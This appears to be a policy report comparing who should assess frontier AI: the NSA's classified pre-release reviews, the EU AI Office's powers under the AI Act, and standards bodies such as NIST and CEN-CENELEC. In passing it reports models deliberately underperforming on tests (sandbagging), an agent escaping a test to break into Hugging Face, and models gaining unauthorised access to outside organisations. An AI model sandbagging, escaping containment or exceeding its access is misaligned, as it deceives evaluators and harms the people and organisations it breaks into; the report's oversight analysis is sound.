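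It did have to provide an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. The index does not identify the models, but the first messages were sent while OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic was waiting to restore Mythos 5.

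| Information | What the developer learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified | Classified |
| Results for its model | Whatever officials think appropriate | Nothing, unless officials choose to release it |
| Text of the framework | Available to companies in the process | Title, date and length |
| Trusted partners for its model | Names, by email or letter | Nothing |

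There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published benchmark would show attackers which abilities the government fears most. Naming a hospital or a power company as a trusted partner might make it a target. The government says the lists come from companies' confidential customer records.

These reasons apply much less to a seven-page description of a procedure. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. But in October the government cited national security as one of its reasons for withholding the framework. Officials could black out any sensitive passages and still publish how long a review takes, who can see a company's model and how the company can object to a decision.

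The government has not named the companies taking part. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in late August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies or disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system. "Access" could mean anything from testing an unreleased model to buying an ordinary subscription.

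### What the NSA can do that others cannot

The case for having the NSA lead testing rests on its knowledge of real attacks. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common internet router's software. A civilian evaluator can confirm that the flaw exists, but an NSA evaluator may also know whether a foreign intelligence service is already exploiting it, whether military networks use the router, and whether only a few governments could previously have found such a flaw. Those facts help evaluators judge whether the model creates a new danger or repeats what capable attackers can already do.

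The agency also has the staff. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the people and skill to attack leading models in tests and to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, far more than the US centre could afford to hire. VandeHei's claim may be too strong, since the US centre has published competent cyber evaluations, but the centre could not handle many large reviews at once. The order provides no funding and relies on existing budgets, which a large agency can stretch more easily than a small one.

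The NSA's secure facilities and long experience of isolating sensitive systems are another advantage. A foreign government would gain a great deal by stealing an unreleased model, and the UK institute's accident in July showed the danger of leaving a test connected to the internet. But the NSA has lost secrets of its own. In 2017, criminals used a leaked NSA hacking tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering details of many companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target.

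A dispute over encryption shows why the government needs this expertise. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the US centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. None had broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Few people outside the NSA could judge how close they were. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The NSA brought forward a public warning and told companies how to move to stronger encryption. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat.

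The same dispute shows a conflict of interest, because the agency's job includes breaking foreign codes. If it asks companies to stop studying how to break them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it wants to protect the public or keep an advantage. Its warning is evidence that it wants to protect the public, since stronger encryption makes its own spying harder. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

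### A tester that also wants to use the models

The NSA wants to use the models it assesses. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Officials interviewed by the New York Times, and cited by Defense One, said the agency is already trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

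An agency in this position may want a low threshold, because it can ask to see any model a month early if it labels that model as covered. It may also not want developers to remove abilities that its own hackers find useful. Its relations with suppliers are another problem. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. The NSA has its own arrangement with the company, but the NSA's director, who decides whether Anthropic's models need extra scrutiny, belongs to the department that Anthropic is suing.

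No published evidence shows that the NSA has skewed a result for these reasons, but outsiders cannot check. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it solves half of 200 secret tasks. It solves 96 on the first attempt and 104 after evaluators give it better tools. The agency could legitimately use either figure, but only the second would make it a covered model. If one body chooses the tasks, tools and threshold, and also benefits from the label, nobody else can tell whether it made those choices for technical reasons or for its own benefit.

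Mistakes are as much of a concern as bias. A faulty prompt or broken tool can ruin a test, as the UK institute found, and outside readers are more likely to notice if they can see the method. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders cannot tell an implementation error from a real problem with a model when the framework is hidden. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* argued similarly, comparing AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking for the framework's release.

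Secrecy may also affect competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft, but a small developer that does not know how the reviews work cannot plan a launch around them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who worried that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

The tests also cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not meet the order's definition. The NSA may be able to judge other risks, but the order does not give it that job. An institute can test for biological weapons, loss of control and hacking together, which is useful because a single model may pose all three risks.

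In August the White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which is a large gap even in testing for hacking. On the same day Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Nobody can recall open-weight models after release, yet the US centre usually tests Chinese ones only once they are public.

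A government can use an intelligence agency's knowledge without putting it in charge of the assessment. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ. In a similar American arrangement, the NSA could write the secret hacking tasks and explain how serious the results are, while a civilian body ran the overall assessment and published what it safely could. That would require a much larger US centre than the current one.

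### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, proposes a smaller change. It accepts secret testing but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres under long-term government contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

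An assessor would examine the evidence, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work this way when it approves cloud services for its own use. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, so that a hospital or water company could find out whether it qualifies.

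The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It gives less attention to the 30-day limit. An outside check lasting ten days would take a third of the government's time with the model, unless the assessor worked alongside the NSA from the start. Sacks's argument for cutting 90 days to 30 suggests the White House would resist a longer review.

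The centres are also only partly independent. The proposal stresses that they take no money from developers and so have no stake in whether a model gets the label. But they depend on the Pentagon, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. A centre that relies on the NSA for its next contract may hesitate to tell the agency that its threshold is wrong. Choosing a centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would reduce that pressure while keeping security clearances. Congress could also have the assessor report its disagreements with the NSA to the intelligence committees, whose members can read classified reports and question the agency's director about them.

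## The European AI Office: a regulator that can also test models

The American system of classified testing is officially voluntary, but much of its force comes from informal requests and export law. The European Union instead sets out its powers over advanced AI in a published law, the AI Act. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and model access from developers, test the models, order changes and impose fines. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has legal powers of this kind, so the Office is the clearest alternative to making an institute the main assessor.

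The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. It works under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. The powers to investigate and penalise took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For models already on sale before August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply.

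### Which models face the strictest rules

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The NSA's reviews cover only the cyber part of this list, and the UK institute leaves most questions of rights to others.

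As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is convenient because a developer can work out the figure before training ends. But it is a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing. The European Commission can therefore designate further models, taking into account test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use.

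A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of these models, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Office may know about a launch months ahead, but the Act does not require the developer to get permission or wait for an official test before releasing the model.

Developers can show that they are complying by signing a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it, that X had signed only the safety chapter, and that Meta had not signed. Meta still has to satisfy the Office in some other way, because the underlying duties are binding even though the code is voluntary. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more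 trust and warns other developers to expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission's powers over models form a sequence, though it can skip some steps. The first, set out in *Article 91* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, is to ask a developer for its documentation and anything else needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline, and the developer has to answer.

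Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can do this to check whether the developer is complying, but only if the developer's documents have proved insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without having to show that the documents were inadequate. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also tell the developer to switch off logging, because it could otherwise see which questions the evaluators ask and adjust the model before the next round.

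Deep access matters because a model may do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Uuk (2026) gives the example of METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had too little information about the model to interpret the results well. The Commission can now demand that kind of information.

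The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can draw them from a standing list, hire them through public procurement or choose members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider their ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk thought the draft of this rule was weak, since the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years. But because so few people are qualified, he also proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028 for evaluators with no current ones. The final text added declarations of interest and let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

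If something is wrong, the European Commission can use *Article 93* to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Under *Article 101*, a developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access to a model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

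| Power over models | Main condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Needed to check compliance | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluate a model | Documents insufficient, or a systemic risk to investigate | Apparently none |
| Request measures | Necessary and appropriate | Apparently none |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and a hearing | Apparently none |

### The scientific panel

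The European Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work at universities. The experts serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three on the panel.

The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk and should face the stricter rules. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

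This gives outside scientists a formal way to challenge the Office's priorities, which their counterparts in Britain and the United States lack. But the panel is not fully independent of the Office. One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the Office's lead scientific adviser. If the panel complained that the Office had overlooked a dangerous model, one of its own members would have been advising the Office on testing.

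The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, AI that improves itself, and whether people can still monitor what models do. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated in November, mentions no alert.

### National authorities and the 2026 amendments

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that national authorities oversee most AI products and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines once a product is on sale. In 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed this division of responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office now has sole charge of most products whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee such AI in some sensitive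 areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and products such as medical devices.

A national authority would therefore still be responsible for the hospital product that drafts discharge summaries if a company sold it in the EU. The European rules also address a problem that the British ones don't, which is that a product's maker may not know what has changed in the underlying model. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the Office to enforce access to that information. The Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

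This help will be of little use for a while. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's press release on the start of enforcement. The Commission has also warned that enforcement depends on member states naming national authorities and giving them enough resources.

*Article 75a* of the amendments, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allows the Office's officials to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and to recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules. The article applies to products under the Office's sole charge, not to models as such. Officials could search an American developer's European office while investigating its chatbot, but the articles on models contain no similar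 power. The developer's training laboratories are also mostly outside the EU.

The Office also became responsible for checking some high-risk products before sale, where the Act already required an outside assessment. The Commission must hand these checks to "notified bodies", independent testing organisations whose fees the product's maker pays. The Office will therefore outsource much of its routine testing, even though it has testing powers of its own.

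### What the Office has done so far

The Office gained its powers during a crisis. In July an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, was therefore a little harsh in complaining that Europe had responded with "silence".

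The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office asked developers whether they had prepared the necessary documents and checked if their models posed systemic risk. Developers of the most powerful models got extra questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that these covered protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring models after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they follow copyright rules.

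In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests and that the Commission was investigating both over the break-ins. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays that report, the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen has confirmed the requests without naming the companies.

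The Office appears not to have gone beyond requesting information. The Commission's public statements on its first months mention no compulsory evaluation, order to a developer or fine. The Office could have started an evaluation without announcing it, since the new rules on evaluations do not require it to publish the results. Uuk had asked for published summaries, with trade secrets removed, so that journalists and the European Parliament could judge the Office's work. For now, Europeans may learn less about a model from their own regulator than from the UK institute, which voluntarily publishes some of its findings.

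The investigation has also revealed a possible gap in the law. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority, and both break-ins happened during tests. The Commission seems to disagree, because Virkkunen said its questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It could argue that a developer selling powerful models in Europe must keep them secure everywhere, and that an escape during a test is evidence of poor security. If the lawyers are right, the Act has much the same weakness that British MPs found in testing only before release, because it would not cover damage a model did inside the company's laboratory.

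### Too few people, and too much paper

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The UK institute, which has no rules to enforce, has more technical experts than both teams combined.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people between them. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just for supervising general-purpose models. Christoph also notes that very few independent evaluators are qualified to test a frontier model. The Office has to compete for them with the developers and the UK institute,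 so more money would not solve the problem quickly.

With so few testers, the Office relies heavily on what developers write about themselves. The Act adds to this reliance by requiring officials to find the documents insufficient before they test a model for compliance. The European Commission defends this approach in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and says formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. It also wrote that one important thing would stay the same in August.

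The Office has good reason to start with documents. A developer's own tests may have taken months and used information that no outsider has, and a small office would waste its evaluators' time by repeating all of them. In its reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, the Office also refused to accept what it was given. But documents contain only what the developer looked for and chose to write down. The UK institute found GPT-5's weaknesses by attacking the model. The Office could use developers' documents to choose two or three models a year to attack in the same way, which is close to Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She also warned against waiting for a major incident, especially with biological risks, where there may be no early warning.

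### Pressure from outside the Office

The Office's place inside the Commission exposes it to political pressure. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the Office supervises are American, so any serious penalty could become a trade dispute, and commissioners worried about tariffs might prefer further talks to a penalty.

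The record on this is mixed. The Commission fined Google despite the hostility, and Fortune (2026) counted billions of euros in fines on big technology companies in a single week that July. But fining a company under an established competition law is easier than defending the first decision under a new law, with evidence from tests that few judges have seen. The Commission may also have good technical reasons for moving slowly, and while the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is being cautious or timid.

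Member states have influence too. The Office must consult their representatives before it evaluates a model, and their governments help to set its budget. A government that hopes to attract a developer's data centre, or that has a national champion such as France's Mistral, could use the consultation or the budget negotiations to argue for leniency. The Commission can still evaluate a model over their objections.

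The Commission also promotes European AI. Fortune describes the new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition, and the lead scientific adviser's job covers both AI adoption and testing. The Office would face suspicion if it penalised an American developer and spared a European one, just as the US centre does over its reports on Chinese models. Its best defence would be to publish its method and main results.

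### A refusal of access, step by step

The closest case to a real refusal of access came before the Office had its powers. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos early, but EU institutions were still pressing for access when OpenAI gave the Commission one of its own new models to examine, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. A Commission spokesperson promised that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos after August. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported. The approaching deadline may have encouraged that offer, but the UK institute had gained access sooner through good relations.

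A refusal today would go differently. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion releases a model in Europe, and researchers soon report that it can take over the control systems of power stations. The scientific panel sends an alert. The Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission adopts a decision giving the company 14 days to provide the model with its safety filters removed. The company refuses, saying that the White House has asked it to wait.

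Refusing access is punishable even if the model turns out to be harmless, so the Commission can start proceedings for a fine. It has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If officials need four weeks to write the findings and another four to reach a decision, the fine comes 13 weeks after the original demand. It could reach €600 million, though it has to be proportionate and the company can challenge it in court.

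The Commission would still not have seen the model. A company that expected to earn several billion euros from the model might accept a single fine, but a penalty that grew with every week of refusal would be harder to ignore. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but sets no amount for them, and Uuk criticised the draft rules for not giving a procedure for imposing them.

Blocking the model would put more pressure on the company. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. The refusal should satisfy the second condition. The first is harder to meet, because the Commission wanted access to find out how dangerous the model was. It would have to rely on the panel's alert, the researchers' report or results from an institute abroad.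 The rules provide for interim measures only before proceedings begin, a limit that Uuk called arbitrary, so officials who rushed to open a fining case might lose their fastest remedy.

Article 93 offers another route. It lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model if this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but restriction and withdrawal have no such condition, so the developer's refusal to allow an evaluation does not rule them out. A court might well accept that a company cannot keep selling a model that it will not let the regulator examine.

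If the same company turned down the UK institute, the institute could only ask again, warn ministers or test the version on public sale. The institute lost access in September 2026 and regained it after 17 days, which is less time than the European rules give a company just to answer the preliminary findings. But it regained access because other people changed their minds. If they hadn't, the institute would have had no further step to take, whereas the Commission could keep increasing the penalties for refusing until the company gave way or left the European market. If the company left, Europeans would be protected from the released product but would lose its benefits, and the Commission would have no model to test.

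## Standards bodies: NIST and the European standards committees

The AI Office can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but the Act sets many of its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems. The EU relies on two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these terms into specific requirements that companies can follow and auditors can check. In the United States, NIST has no comparable legal role, but it develops tests and measurement methods for others to use. Standards bodies have a good claim to lead if the main difficulty in assessing AI is agreeing how to measure it, but a much weaker one if the difficulty is getting access to models or deciding how much risk to allow.

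### How a standard becomes an assessment

EN 18286 is the first European standard written to support the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop, document and maintain its AI. It applies to makers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. After national standards bodies agreed on the text, CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July.

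A national accreditation body usually examines an auditor's staff, methods and independence, and a government authority then designates the auditor as a notified body. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), each designation covers only certain types of AI, so an auditor approved for AI in medical devices cannot automatically assess face recognition. Auditors already approved for some regulated products may assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends about six months before the AI Act's rules for those products begin, so these auditors will need a new designation to do this work once it becomes compulsory.

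The third step is the check. An auditor using EN 18286 might ask a company for its procedure for finding bias in a hiring tool, then look for records showing that staff followed it for a recent version of the tool. But under Article 43 of the AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool does this check itself, as do the makers of most other high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are an exception. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 43*, their makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant standards, and must otherwise use a notified body. Standards can therefore affect who does the assessment as well as how they do it. Applying EN 18286 alone would not allow a maker to assess its own system, because that standard covers the company's management and not the system's accuracy or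 security. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the place of any notified body.

In the last step, the European Commission reviews the finished text and, if it accurately reflects the Act, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This citation gives the standard its legal effect. EN 18286 became applicable in this way on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows it is now presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirement unless a regulator proves otherwise.

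That presumption is narrow, because a company could keep excellent records and still sell a hiring tool that rejects too many qualified women. EN 18286 should make the company more likely to look for the problem, but separate standards on data, accuracy and risk management, which are not ready, will have to cover the tool itself.

### NIST's evaluation platform

On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a voluntary programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). The US centre also belongs to NIST, but a different division runs this programme. Outside organisations supply a task and a dataset that nobody else has, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a sealed environment. The data stays secret, so developers cannot train their models on it.

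The programme began with three tests of how well models interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the data, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for an unnamed example model.

| Field | What the model has to do | Trials | Example model's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Estimate whether an image shows a single quantum dot, a double one or none | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 |
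| Genomics | Decide whether a set of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 |

The genomics score shows how a single common measure can be very useful to a laboratory considering a model for checking genetic data. NIST averages two error rates, which are how often the model rejects a correct set and how often it accepts an incorrect one. Flipping a coin would give an average of 0.5. The example model scored 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57, so it did reliably worse than a coin.

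The three AITE tasks measure competence, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as focused on safety. A model's results on these tasks don't show whether it is dangerous. The US centre, by contrast, investigates whether a model could help someone attack a network and how easily an attacker can defeat its safeguards.

The two also differ in how they get models and what they publish. The US centre can download a Chinese open-weight model, whereas AITE tests what people submit, so a developer expecting a poor result can stay away. For models in the programme, however, NIST's publication rules are stricter than the US centre's practice with American models. NIST (2026) promises in its road map to publish each eligible model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty.

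NIST eventually wants AITE to include hundreds of tests, but it launched with three, and how fast it expands depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect similar results on new tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. AITE could become a valuable public record of what AI does well. In its present form it cannot replace an institute, because it has no tests for catastrophic risks and no right to access unreleased models.

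### Three and a half years for one standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. In April 2025 the two organisations told Euronews (2025) the standards would not be ready until 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless moved the deadline to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the organisations missed that date too. By late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, meaning one that the Commission had requested and cited in the Official Journal.

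Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the scale of the task, which involves hundreds of experts, and arguments over working methods and who may take part. In a separate account, Smith adds that the committee must get an unusually diverse group to agree, and that existing international standards do not cover some of the Act's requirements.

The European committees could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that had been available since December 2023. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the EU AI Act. The committees therefore had to write their own, and a company that had already adopted the international standard could not rely on it for the presumption of conformity with the Act.

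In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts, all already active in the work, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A smaller group can agree on a text faster, but it also leaves fewer people to object, and wide participation is one of the main reasons to trust a standards committee.

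The Digital Omnibus cites the missing standards, along with the late creation of national authorities, as a reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules for hiring tools and similar systems will now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool before then may have a claim under discrimination law, but the tool's maker will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data and accuracy.

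If the committees are late, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. A spokesperson told Euronews in 2025 that the Commission might consider temporary solutions, but lawmakers postponed the dates instead. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay does not solve the underlying problem, which is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. If so, standards delivered on time would have clarified those requirements without reducing them.

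None of this delayed the AI Office's powers over frontier models. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers instead to the code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity. The AI Office, which has the strongest powers over frontier AI of any European body, has therefore begun its work without the standards committees.

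### Who sits on the committees

A standards committee depends on people who can give it time, often for years. Large companies can pay engineers to attend. Those engineers may know better than anyone which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests that their employer's products will pass. Consumer groups and trade unions take part as well, though a group with one specialist cannot follow every draft as closely as a company with ten. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) keeps trade unionists informed about the committee's progress.

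Outsiders have trouble judging how much this matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the standards organisations do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes. It also argued that the European Commission had not ensured a balance of interests, as CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* reports. The Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), saying that transparency was a key principle and that every participant had to follow a code of conduct.

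In a letter to the Commission about the complaint, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called the issues "significant" because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman's request does not bind the Commission.

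Secret minutes make it hard to show that companies haven't weakened the standards, though the secrecy doesn't prove that they have. A body that wants to lead because it has broad consent should be able to show who gave it.

### What standards bodies could lead

The best argument for standards bodies is that their methods are repeatable. The US centre and DeepSeek disagreed about how far one of DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, largely because they had chosen different tests. A standard that fixed the tests, the number of attempts and the weighting of the scores would probably have settled most of that dispute. Such a standard could also help governments that have no evaluators of their own.

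NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which was open for comment until October, helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital and a bank would get more relevant results that way, but if each designs a different test, nobody can easily compare the products they tested.

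International reach is another advantage of standards bodies. UK AISI lists Kenya, Singapore and the EU among the members of the institutes' network, but not China. China belongs to ISO, the main international standards organisation, so Chinese and American experts can work on the same text there. But as ISO/IEC 42001 shows, a text acceptable to many countries may still not fit the law of any one of them.

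Slowness is a serious weakness for tests of frontier models. Almost 41 months passed between the Commission's request and the citation of EN 18286. At the slower of the rates that the UK institute has measured, a doubling every eight months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish would have grown more than thirtyfold in that time. A test written at the start would probably have been too easy by the end. A management standard stays useful for longer, because a duty to keep records and investigate faults makes sense however capable the model is.

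In March 2025, NIST began a project to speed up the writing of standards with "zero drafts". It writes a first text with public comments and offers it to the standards organisations, instead of waiting for a committee to produce one. NIST chose AI testing as one of the first two topics. This could save time at the beginning, but the committee still has to reach agreement.

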